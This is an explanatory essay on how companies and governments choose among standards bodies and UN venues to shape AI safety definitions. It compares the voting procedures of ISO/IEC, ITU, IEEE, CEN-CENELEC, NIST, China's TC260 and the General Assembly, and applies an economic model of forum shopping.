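# Forum Shopping over AI Safety Definitions: Standards Bodies and Diplomatic Venues

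## Standards, standards bodies and forum shopping

Forum shopping over AI safety definitions means choosing whichever organisation is most likely to define safe artificial intelligence in a favourable way. This is possible because no single organisation is responsible for the definition. An engineers' committee under two Geneva organisations, a European committee working at the European Commission's request, a Chinese government agency and the UN General Assembly can all address what makes an AI system safe, and they need not agree. The result may be a glossary entry, a test method or a rule that a product has to meet.

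### What a technical standard is

*AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business, describes standards as documents that set requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Some standards cover physical things, such as the dimensions of a plug, while others cover how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 42001, which the ICC calls the cornerstone of AI standards, is of the second kind. A company that adopts it has to assess and reduce risks, document its data and communicate clearly with customers, and independent auditors can check that it does. Certification therefore applies to the company's management and does not rate the safety of any particular model.

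Publication by a standards body does not make a standard binding. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules depend on this point. According to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory. In practice the gap is narrower, because governments and buyers can give a standard force by referring to it. For this reason, *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) calls standards only "nominally voluntary".

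Legislatures pass laws, which carry penalties, such as the fines in the EU's AI Act. States negotiate treaties, which bind those that ratify them. In a declaration, states announce a shared position without taking on a legal duty, as they did in the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) class statutes and treaties as hard law, and standards, declarations and resolutions as soft law, but warn that soft texts can acquire considerable strength in practice. The grouping is sensible, but it puts standards together with declarations, which are written very differently. Diplomats can simply agree that AI should be safe, while engineers writing a test method have to decide what to feed into the system and what to record.

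### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations whose members are national bodies, one per country. They handle AI through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, the subcommittee resolved to add societal concerns to its programme. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 published projects and 61 active ones. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, an American, as chair until the end of 2027.

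The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN's telecommunications agency. Its full members are states, though companies can join its technical work. Its standardization sector publishes ITU Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a state writes them into its own law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that elections for the ITU's leadership have become more contentious as the United States, the EU and China disagree over how far governments should control the internet.

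The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Individuals and companies write its standards, and no country has a vote. When Cihon surveyed the field in 2019, AI work at IEEE dealt mainly with ethical concerns, while work at ISO dealt mainly with market efficiency.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, considers international standards for adoption. It also has a task that SC 42 lacks, which Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, describes as writing texts that underpin EU legislation, policies and values. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act's high-risk provisions. CEN and CENELEC (2025) later took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. Portail Qualité now lists a quality-management standard for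 the Act, EN 18286, as published in 2026.

National agencies have quite different roles. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates advanced models. A private organisation, ANSI, casts the American vote in ISO. The British Standards Institution (BSI) both publishes national standards and votes for the United Kingdom. In China, a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), holds the vote, and a committee called TC260 writes national cybersecurity standards, including security requirements for generative AI.

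The UN works on AI through several processes. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, in September 2024, and in August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These are diplomatic venues, where states negotiate texts that are not engineering documents.

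### Many institutions and no hierarchy

The wording of the Global Digital Compact illustrates how these organisations relate to one another. In it, according to the ICC, the General Assembly called on standards organisations to collaborate on AI standards that uphold safety and human rights, but it could not instruct them to do so. SC 42 has formal liaisons with many other organisations, including the ITU, IEEE, UNESCO and the European Commission. Liaison organisations can see the subcommittee's documents and contribute, but they have no authority over the final text.

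Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor coined the term in 2004 in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, a study of who controls seeds and other plant genetic material. An earlier version, Raustiala (2003), counted at least six major sets of rules on the subject, which partly overlapped and had no agreed ranking.

The theory depends mostly on the lack of a ranking among international bodies. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, point out that rules overlap inside countries too, but there a court, a legislature or an election can settle which one prevails. International bodies have nothing comparable, so a decision in one can unsettle a decision in another. They also argue that identical membership would not remove the problem, because an institution with an economic mandate, a staff of economists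 and regular contact with industry will tend to read the same rule differently from one with an environmental mandate and many campaigners at its meetings.

That second point also applies to AI. Many of the same countries send technical experts to SC 42 and diplomats to the General Assembly, and a country's experts may well agree to a text that its diplomats would not have written.

Tallberg and colleagues judge that AI governance is already a regime complex. They cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, against 154 from national authorities, and they find that no institution had become the core global regulator. But a law can create a local ranking by singling out a particular text. The ICC notes that within the EU, ISO and IEEE standards stay voluntary unless the European bodies recognise them, whereas a harmonised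 standard (one that the Commission has requested and cited in support of an EU law) gives companies a recognised route to compliance. Someone who loses an argument in SC 42 can therefore still shape the terms of sale in Europe by winning it in JTC 21.

### Forum shopping and two related strategies

The phrase "forum shopping" comes from litigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024) applies it to plaintiffs who file where they expect the rules, judges or juries to favour them. Juenger (1989), in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International*, found the phrase's first mention in a judicial opinion in 1952, but a law professor told Juenger of using it as early as 1927. Lawyers usually mean it as a reproach, but Juenger quotes William Rehnquist, then an associate justice of the US Supreme Court, describing forum shopping without alarm as the strategy of "countless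 plaintiffs".

States could not shop in this way until they had several forums to choose from, and according to *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* (2020), there were too few before the Second World War for the strategy to matter much. *Forum Shopping before International Tribunals* (Pauwelyn and Salles, 2009) describes a later case that shows how much can depend on the choice. Mexico and the United States disagreed over Mexico's sugar quotas under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and each wanted a forum that would rule on the other's conduct. Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel, but by its account the United States refused to appoint panelists. Mexico then retaliated with a tax on American soft drinks. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO and won, over Mexico's objection that the whole dispute belonged under NAFTA. Mexico's original sugar claim was still undecided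 when Pauwelyn and Salles wrote.

Scholars of international relations have since extended the idea from courts to rule-making of any kind, but standards bodies lack some of the checks that courts have. A defendant who dislikes the plaintiff's choice of court can sometimes have the case moved, and a judge without jurisdiction must dismiss or transfer it. Nobody can transfer a draft AI standard from SC 42 to the ITU on the ground that the ITU is the proper venue. Two standards bodies can also publish conflicting texts and leave both in circulation indefinitely.

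Regime shifting, a more ambitious strategy, is Alter and Raustiala's term for moving negotiations, lawmaking or standard-setting to another venue to change the status quo. The new venue usually appeals because it starts from different principles. Developing countries that disliked the WTO's agreement on intellectual property took the subject to bodies concerned with health and biodiversity, where the burdens patents impose are more likely to need justifying.

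A dissatisfied actor can also found a rival body, or threaten to. Alter and Raustiala discuss this as "contested multilateralism", and one of their examples is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created as a counterweight to the older lending institutions. The United States tried to undermine the bank, but it still pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year.

These categories overlap, and Alter and Raustiala themselves treat regime shifting as one mode of forum shopping. Still, the distinction is useful for AI. A company that took its preferred safety test to IEEE because it expected resistance in ISO would be engaged in ordinary forum shopping between two engineering bodies. A government that moved the same question to a UN venue that begins from human rights or economic development would be shifting regimes, because the delegates there would be arguing about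 different issues. Setting up a new institute with a few allies avoids the existing bodies, but the founders then have to persuade everyone else to take it seriously.

### Three levels of definition: the word "robust"

A body can define safety at three levels: vocabulary (what a word means), measurement (how to measure a property) and requirement (what a system must achieve). The word "robust", which appears in nearly every official text on safe AI, has a history at each level.

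Vocabulary comes from documents such as ISO/IEC 22989, which, as the Norwegian research centre NorwAI explains, supplies concepts and terms for use in other standards. Yet standards still define the same term differently. arc42, a software-quality site, reproduces the definition from ISO/IEC 25059, under which a robust AI system can maintain "its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". An older definition from ISO, the IEC and IEEE, reproduced in *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a systems-engineering reference, concerns correct functioning despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The newer definition is far broader, and no finite test could show that a system meets it. Other definitions refer to maintaining "performance", but arc42 warns that software engineers typically use that word for speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it for how well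 a system does its task.

Measuring robustness requires deciding what to vary and what to count. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report, surveys existing methods of assessing the robustness of neural networks and sets no requirements. A companion standard covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a stated property. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* is a project to adopt that standard in Europe with identical text. ISO/IEC's draft third part of the series uses the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989 and adds the term "stability", defined as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

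In symbols, let $f$ be a system that assigns labels to images, and let $P(x)$ be the set of altered versions of an image $x$ that the tester has specified. The system is stable at $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in P(x).$$

Whether a system counts as stable depends on who chooses $P$, since the same system may tolerate small changes in brightness and fail completely when someone deliberately tries to deceive it. The definition also doesn't require correct outputs, so a program that labels every X-ray "healthy" is perfectly stable.

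A requirement specifies what a system has to achieve, and may attach a consequence to achieving it. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists robustness as item 7 in the European Commission's request for AI Act standards. Once the Commission has cited the eventual standard, a company whose high-risk system meets it would gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law would presume the system satisfies the requirements the standard covers. JTC 21 is still working out which document should cover robustness. DIN, the German national standards body, lists a project begun in September 2025 that combined accuracy and robustness in one document, but its *AI trustworthiness framework* listing has a separate part for robustness, begun on 4 August 2026.

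A hypothetical example shows how the definition of robustness can determine whether a system passes. A hospital tests an X-ray classifier on 1,000 images, and it labels 920 correctly. When testers apply the specified perturbations, the label never changes on 950 images, but 70 of those were mislabelled from the start, so only 880 are both correct and unchanging. Suppose the pass mark is 90%. A committee that measures stability would pass the classifier with 95%, while one that measures correctness under perturbation would fail it with 88%. A third committee might read "maintain its level" as a ratio, 880 out of the original 920, and pass it with nearly 96%. All three could fairly say that they had tested for robustness.

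A standard's scope matters as much as its arithmetic. The ISO/IEC series covers neural networks for any use, while the European request concerns high-risk systems of any design. A neural network that recommends films therefore falls within the series but outside the request's high-risk scope. So the choice of body can affect which systems a definition covers, what testers measure and who passes. It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. The ICC, whose members would bear the cost of conflicting rules, lists robustness and safety among the terms that bodies define differently, but considers it unclear whether the inconsistencies will lead to significant differences in implementation.

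## How each body admits members, agrees a text and publishes it

Suppose an AI company has written a test that measures how often a language model gives usable help to someone planning a cyberattack. The test specifies the prompts, the tools the model may use and how graders score its answers, and the company wants everyone else to adopt it. The company could vote on the test itself in some bodies, but in others only its country can vote, so the company would first have to win support for it in its own country.

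### ISO and the IEC

The company cannot submit its test to SC 42 directly. Under the current Directives (ISO/IEC 2026, 21st edition), a proposal for a new standard has to come from inside the ISO/IEC system or from an outside organisation with "category A" liaison, the closest grade. In practice the company would have to persuade its national body, or an industry association with category A status, to sponsor the test.

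The sponsor nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft if it can, or at least an outline. SC 42's participating members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of the approving members nominate experts to work on it. Abstentions and unexplained votes against the project don't count.

A working group writes the text. National bodies nominate most of its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and work by consensus, so there is no vote by country at this stage. Large employers benefit most because they can pay several people to attend every meeting, and a national body may nominate more than one employee from the same company unless the committee sets a limit.

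The resulting committee draft goes out for at least eight weeks of comments, after which the chair judges whether the members have reached consensus. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, and the Directives add that such opposition is not a veto. Judging consensus gives some influence to those who run the committee, and SC 42 has an American chair and an American secretariat. Both must set national positions aside, the chair has no vote, and any two participating members who disagree with the next step can force a discussion at a meeting. The chair therefore probably has more influence over a project's pace than over its result.

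The draft then goes to every national body for a 12-week vote called the enquiry, including bodies that took no part in the drafting. It needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Let $Y$ and $N$ be the votes for and against, with $p$ marking participating members and $o$ marking all other national bodies. The draft passes when

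$$\frac{Y_p}{Y_p+N_p}\ge\frac{2}{3}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{N_p+N_o}{Y_p+N_p+Y_o+N_o}\le\frac{1}{4}.$$

If only participating members vote, the second condition is the stricter one. If all 49 members of SC 42 vote and none abstains, 33 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 16 against are almost a third of the total, so the draft fails. It would need 37 votes in favour. If 20 national bodies from outside the committee also vote in favour, the 16 votes against fall to 23% of the total and the draft passes.

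Countries that never joined the committee can help get a test approved even if a third of the committee's members oppose it. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as India's, and this favours whoever has the most allies among national bodies.

If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, the draft normally goes to a final six-week ballot with the same two thresholds. On the default timings, voting and consultation alone take 38 weeks. A project that has not reached the final ballot after 36 months lapses automatically, though the committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. The limit excludes time that laboratories spend checking whether they get matching results from a test, which would help a project on AI safety definitions. The deadline protects proposers from endless discussion but gives opponents a reason to raise objections slowly.

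### Fast-track and its replacement

For years, an organisation with a finished document could skip most of these stages through a "fast-track" procedure. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, had a similar route for specifications from outside consortia. ISO (2026) announced in a circular to members that a single "adoption process" would replace both from 5 October 2026.

Under the new process, a participating member, the committee secretariat or a category A liaison can propose an existing document from any source if its original publisher consents. The committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to consider it, again with a two-thirds threshold. If the ballot passes and the chair agrees, the document goes straight to the 12-week enquiry. If the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends. The document can then continue only through the ordinary stages,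 and only if its submitter chose that option at the start.

Voters therefore face close to a yes-or-no choice on a text that others wrote. This favours companies that can agree among themselves before they approach ISO. Our company could form a consortium with its competitors, publish the test through it and apply for the consortium to become a "Recognized Submitter". Approval requires an eight-week ballot and another two-thirds majority, and the status initially lasts two years. Each document the consortium then submits needs 16 weeks of voting.

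For urgent market needs, ISO and the IEC also publish Publicly Available Specifications, which are easier to approve. These can contain requirements, but need only a simple majority of the participating members who vote in an eight-week ballot. If the text comes from outside, the chair alone can start the ballot. ISO and the IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Two companies could therefore get rival tests for the same dangerous behaviour published under the ISO/IEC name.

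ISO and the IEC own the copyright in what they publish and sell most of their standards, so anyone who wanted to check what test a certified model had passed might have to buy the standard that describes it.

### The ITU

Companies can pay to join the ITU's standardization sector as "sector members". A sector member can send its test to a study group, the ITU's equivalent of a technical committee, without going through a national standards body. This test would probably go to Study Group 17, which handles security. The ITU also sets up focus groups, which are free and open to non-members. They can explore a subject and write reports, but only a study group can turn the work into a Recommendation.

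Once a study group has a mature draft, ITU rules make the "alternative approval process" the default and reserve the "traditional" one for texts with "policy or regulatory implications". The edition now in force, ITU (2024), did not change the alternative process.

Under the ITU's alternative process, states and sector members have four weeks to comment. A draft that attracts no comments, or only corrections of typing errors, becomes a Recommendation without a vote. If a dispute goes to a study group meeting, at least two states must object to stop approval. The traditional process is slower, and only governments decide. The ITU consults its member states, and at least 70% of those that reply must support taking a decision. A single state at the meeting can then block the text.

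Our test could plausibly go through either approval process. The company would describe it as a measurement method, while a government that expected regulators to use it could argue that it has regulatory implications. The government could do so even after the alternative process has begun, because ITU's *About AAP* lists a move to the traditional process among the possible outcomes for a draft. Companies have more to gain from the alternative process, in which they comment alongside states and silence counts as agreement. A government that mainly wants to block a Recommendation is better off with the traditional one.

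States also control what the ITU works on. Every four years they meet in a Plenipotentiary Conference, where each has one vote, to set the organisation's strategy and budget and elect its leaders. Sector members can attend but not vote, so governments can narrow a study group's field even when a company has a strong position in that group. Anyone can download the ITU's Recommendations for free.

### IEEE

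The company can start a project at IEEE without involving a government. It finds a standards committee willing to sponsor it, and the committee asks the IEEE SA Standards Board, which oversees all of IEEE's standards work, to authorise the project. Approval lasts four years and can be extended.

IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* allow two working methods. Under the individual method, participants act on their own qualifications and experience, and ordinary members of a working group pay no membership fee. Under the entity method, participants are organisations, such as companies, universities and government agencies. Only paying members can vote, and each has one vote. Non-members may watch the meetings but do not receive the drafts.

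The individual method favours employers that can send many specialists. The entity method gives a start-up the same vote as Google, if the start-up can afford to join, and also suits companies that want to instruct their representatives openly, which the bylaws allow. A campaign group with a few volunteers would probably do better under the individual method, where it can help write the text without paying for membership.

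After the working group finishes, a separate balloting group votes. According to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, people can join this group if they are IEEE SA members or pay a fee for that ballot, and each classifies their own interest, for example as a producer, a user or a member of the general public. No category may make up more than one-third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. To pass, at least 75% of the group must return a vote, and at least 75% of those voting for or against must approve. The result is invalid if 30% or more of the returned votes are abstentions. If the text then changes substantively, the group holds another ballot of at least ten days. Finally, at least 75% of the Standards Board members present must approve the standard.

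The one-third limit still lets a single category block a test, though not pass one alone. In a balloting group of 36 people, 12 of them from AI developers, a test needs 27 votes if everyone votes for or against, so ten of the 12 could defeat it. The categories also don't account for nationality, and two employees of the same company could choose different ones.

IEEE has a separate rule against dominance by a company or group. Participants must disclose their employer and anyone who pays for their participation. If the Standards Board finds dominance, the default remedy is to merge the dominating party's votes into one. IEEE SA hears appeals about procedure but not about technical decisions, so someone who believes that a test in a standard measures the wrong thing cannot appeal on that ground.

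The public can comment for 60 days from the start of the first ballot, but anyone outside the group has to buy the draft to read it. IEEE also sells most finished standards, though some are free, including several on AI ethics.

IEEE SA also encourages other organisations to adopt IEEE standards under a formal agreement. A company could therefore win a vote among individuals at IEEE, then ask a sympathetic national body to propose the finished standard to SC 42 under the new adoption process. The company would still need approval from two-thirds of the participating members, but it would not have had to write the text with them.

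### CEN and CENELEC

A European company would normally take its test to its national standards body, though trade associations and the European Commission can also propose projects to CEN and CENELEC. Under the rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026), the organisations' Technical Boards decide whether to accept the work, and at least five members must commit to taking part. A "standstill" then begins, during which national members may not publish competing standards. They may still publish an unchanged ISO or IEC standard if no European one exists yet, so a company that already has its test in an SC 42 standard keeps some of its advantage.

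CEN's drafting process resembles ISO's. ITS Standards' *How we work*, which describes CEN's committee on transport systems, explains that national members nominate the experts who write the text. The draft then goes out for comment in each country, and Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* notes that anyone with an interest can respond at that stage.

Europe differs most in its voting rules. CEN requires approval from 55% of the members voting, representing at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of a separate set of weighted votes.

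Both formulas favour large countries. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population. If every EU member voted, those two and one medium-sized ally such as Belgium could keep a draft below the 65% it needs under CEN's rule. In SC 42, the same three countries would have three votes out of 49.

CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice on standards that the Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act. One count covers all members, and the other covers only the national bodies of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, which CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* calls "Blue-type" members. If the Blue-type members approve a text, it passes even when the full membership rejects it. If they reject a text that the full membership approves, the matter goes to the Technical Board. If the Board does not agree, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

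The British body, BSI, can therefore debate and vote on an AI Act standard, but it cannot outvote the EU's members. American and Chinese national bodies have no vote in either count. A foreign company can still take part through a European subsidiary if a national body nominates its experts, so the rules exclude foreign governments more effectively than foreign companies. National members publish and usually sell the resulting standards.

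### National agencies

NIST has no members and holds no ballots. Its staff publish a draft, invite comments from anyone, revise the text and release the final guidance for free. The company could submit its test as a comment, and its critics could comment too. This process favours organisations that have the resources to write long technical responses, but NIST officials, who answer to the US administration, decide what to change.

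In 2025 NIST also began a pilot project to write "zero drafts". Its staff gather views on a subject, such as the testing and evaluation of AI, then write a preliminary standard and pass it to a standards body as a starting point. Under ISO/IEC rules, a sponsor should bring a first draft if possible, and a zero draft lets American delegates arrive with one that American companies have already had a chance to shape. Other members can rewrite it, but they start from its structure and vocabulary.

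In China the test would go to TC260, where officials, companies and research institutes draft standards in working groups. The committee invites public comments and votes on the draft, and the government then approves and issues the national standard. The committee released a public draft of its security requirements for generative AI in May 2024, and the government issued the final version in April 2025. This took far less time than ISO allows for a project. Government agencies benefit most, because they control the programme of work and the final approval. Domestic companies with a place in the drafting group benefit next most. China publishes most of its national standards online without charge.

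### The UN General Assembly

Only a state can put a draft resolution to the General Assembly. A state might propose that countries test advanced models for dangerous behaviour before release, but it would probably leave the prompts and scoring method to others. Each of the 193 members has one vote. Most subjects need a simple majority and the UN Charter requires two-thirds on important questions, but diplomats often negotiate until they can adopt a text without a vote. Small and developing countries gain the most from these rules, because many of them have no AI industry and few experts to send to SC 42, but all of them have a delegation in New York.

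The UN General Assembly's two AI bodies do not write standards either. The Assembly adopted their founding resolution without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). One of the bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, and its task is to assess and synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. Under the resolution, the panel elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, can set up working groups, and updates the Assembly up to twice a year.

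The panel's members serve in a personal capacity from February 2026 to February 2029 and write annual reports. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they came from more than 2,600 candidates and that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. If the panel found our company's test convincing, it could describe the supporting evidence in a report, which might influence governments but would not make the test a standard.

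The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss international cooperation. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. A company can make its case there without a national sponsor, but the Dialogue holds no ballots. UN resolutions and reports are free to read.

### The procedures compared

The durations below are not strictly comparable, because some are deadlines for a whole project and others are individual cases or single stages.

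| Body | Members | Voting unit | Threshold | Duration | Cost of taking part | Access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National bodies | One vote per country | Two-thirds of participating members voting; no more than one-quarter of all votes against | Up to 36 months to reach the final ballot, with one extension of up to 12 months | National dues, travel and experts' time | Mostly sold |
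| ITU | States; companies as sector members | States, if a draft is contested | Alternative: no substantive comments, or at most one state opposed at a meeting. Traditional: 70% of replying states, then no state opposed | Four-week comment period after drafting; months under the traditional process | Annual fee for companies; focus groups free | Free |
| IEEE | Individuals or organisations | One vote per person or organisation | 75% of ballots returned and 75% approval | Up to four years, extendable | Membership or a fee per ballot; no fee for most members of individual working groups | Mostly sold |
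| CEN-CENELEC | European national bodies | Weighted national votes | CEN: 55% of members voting and 65% of population. CENELEC: simple majority and 71% of weighted votes | About three years from the Commission's request to EN 18286 | National dues and experts' time | Mostly sold |
| NIST | None | None | Agency decides after public comment | No fixed limit | Time to write comments | Free |
| TC260 (China) | Agencies, companies and institutes | Committee members | Committee vote, then government approval | 11 months from public draft to final text for the generative AI requirements | Experts' time | Mostly free |
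| UN General Assembly | 193 states | One vote per state | Simple majority; two-thirds on important questions; often no vote | 11 months from the Global Digital Compact to the panel's founding resolution | UN dues and a delegation | Free |

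## Why actors prefer one body to another

Companies often accept stricter bodies because approval is worth little if nobody believes it. If the company with the cyberattack test needed only approval, it would go to whichever body rejects the fewest proposals. Lerner and Tirole (2006) model this trade-off between easy approval and credibility mathematically in *A Model of Forum Shopping*.

### A model of the choice

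The model begins with a sponsor who has an idea and needs other people to use it. The sponsor might be an author, a firm issuing securities or a company that wants its technology to become a standard. The users can't fully judge the idea themselves, so the sponsor asks a certifier, such as a standards body, to examine and endorse it. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version in which the users' benefit from adopting the proposal is

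$$U=a+b+c.$$

Here $a$ is the appeal everyone can see, $b$ is hidden quality, which neither the sponsor nor the users know at the start, and $c$ is the sponsor's concessions to users, such as free licences for its patents. Users adopt the proposal if they expect $U$ to be at least zero, the value of keeping what they have or choosing a rival.

The sponsor moves first, choosing a body and a level of concessions. The body then examines the proposal, learns $b$ and decides whether to endorse. It takes account of both the users' benefit and the sponsor's profit $\pi(c)$, which falls as concessions rise, and it endorses if

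$$U+\alpha\,\pi(c)\ge 0.$$

The weight $\alpha$ measures how friendly the body is to sponsors. At $\alpha=0$ a body endorses only what benefits users, while at a high $\alpha$ it will endorse a proposal that leaves users slightly worse off if the sponsor gains enough. Users decide last, when they know $\alpha$ but still can't see $b$.

A simplified example leaves out concessions and describes a body's leniency by a single cutoff, $t$. The body endorses any proposal whose hidden quality is at least $t$, and $b$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. After an endorsement, users know that $b$ lies between $t$ and 1, so on average it is $(1+t)/2$. They adopt if

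$$a+\frac{1+t}{2}\ge 0,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad t\ge -1-2a.$$

For a proposal with $a=0.1$, even a body that endorses everything ($t=-1$) meets this condition, so the sponsor goes there and succeeds every time. Users learn nothing about $b$ from the endorsement, but they would have adopted the proposal anyway.

For a proposal with $a=-0.3$, the same body is useless to the sponsor. Users know it would have endorsed anything, so their estimate of $b$ stays at zero. They still expect to lose 0.3, and they refuse. The sponsor needs a body that rejects enough bad proposals for its approval to change users' minds.

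| Cutoff $t$ | Chance of endorsement | Users' expected benefit after endorsement | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | −0.30 | 0% |
| −0.7 | 85% | −0.15 | 0% |
| −0.4 | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.45 | 25% |

The sponsor does best by choosing the body with $t=-0.4$, the most lenient one that still persuades users, and the proposal then passes with probability 0.7. Users would be happier with a proposal endorsed by a stricter body, but the sponsor gains nothing from that and its proposal would fail more often.

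Concessions are another way to persuade, and weak proposals have more to gain from them. In the example, a concession worth $c$ to users raises the proposal's visible appeal from $a$ to $a+c$. As long as $a+c$ is between −1 and 0, the sponsor's best chance of success is $1+a+c$. With $a=-0.3$, a concession worth 0.1 lets the sponsor move to a more lenient body and raises the chance from 70% to 80%, so it is worth making if it costs less than an eighth of the sponsor's profit. With $a=-0.8$, the same concession raises the chance from 20% to 30%, so it is worth making if it costs less than a third of the profit.

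Lerner and Tirole mainly predict that sponsors of attractive proposals choose friendly bodies and concede little, while sponsors of weak ones choose tougher bodies and concede more. An earlier version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, also shows that a sponsor with a full range of bodies to choose from loses nothing by letting the chosen body decide on the concessions. If the range is limited, the sponsor has to concede more than it would like.

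All of this depends on users knowing how lenient each body is. A hospital that sees "ISO/IEC" on the cover may not know that a Publicly Available Specification is easier to approve than a full International Standard. If it doesn't, it will give the specification too much credit, and a sponsor with a weak safety test could exploit this.

### Evidence from nearly 60 bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the prediction on the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body from zero to four for friendliness to sponsors. A body earned one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, approving standards by majority vote and being founded after 1995. A second score measured concessions, based on the body's patent licensing requirements and whether members had to accept its rulings in disputes.

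The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to demand less, and this relationship held after controlling for technical field. Bodies with binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4 on the friendliness scale, compared with 1.6 for the others. Bodies in fields with more mature standards also tended to be friendlier to sponsors. Chiao and colleagues count this as support because they treat maturity as a sign that a proposal is attractive.

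This is decent evidence about how bodies write their rules, but weaker evidence about forum shopping. The data describe the policies in force in October 2002 and don't include any sponsor's choice of body. Only 9% of the bodies, about five organisations, had a dispute-resolution mechanism. Bodies that had already failed are also missing, since their websites rarely survive.

This pattern may not hold for AI safety. Chiao and colleagues show mathematically that it can reverse when there are few bodies, because a lenient body may have to demand large concessions to make users trust its endorsement, while a strict one may ask for little in order to attract strong proposals. In their data, the link was weaker where bodies had fewer competitors. The median body shared its technical sub-field with 13.5 others, whereas a company seeking an international definition of safe AI has perhaps four or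 five serious candidates. The researchers also excluded standard-setting by governments because they considered its institutions and incentives too different.

### What governments look for

Busch (2007) argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that a government with a trade complaint considers the precedent a ruling would set as well as its chance of winning. A ruling under a regional agreement affects its dealings with a few neighbours, whereas any WTO member can use the reasoning in a WTO ruling, including against the government that won. A government may therefore file regionally, or not file at all, even when it has a strong case. Similarly, a country that persuades a worldwide body to adopt a strict AI safety definition, hoping to constrain a rival's companies, may later find other countries applying that definition to its own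 companies.

*Regime Shifting* (Helfer 2004) examines the developing countries that took intellectual property issues outside the WTO. These countries used the new venues to develop alternative principles, many of them non-binding, and then brought them back to the trade negotiations as arguments. They didn't expect the new venues to overrule the WTO. Helfer also noted that powerful states may tolerate such a move because it shifts a grievance to a venue where it can do little harm. A debate on AI safety in a UN forum could serve either purpose, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

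The sponsor in the economic model compares every available body before choosing. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, think real governments and companies are less thorough. They describe four options: using the institution that already handles a subject, selecting another existing one, changing an institution's rules, or creating a new one. Each option takes more effort than the one before and has a less predictable result, so actors usually stay with the familiar institution until it produces a result they can't accept. If they are right, SC 42 gets much of its AI work simply because it was set up early.

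*Contested Multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) looks at what happens once actors are unhappy enough to leave an institution. A dissatisfied coalition must first find that it can't get what it wants inside the existing institution. It also needs a credible alternative, which may be another existing body or a new one. In 2009, Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewables. Sometimes a credible threat to leave is enough, because the existing institution may change to keep its members.

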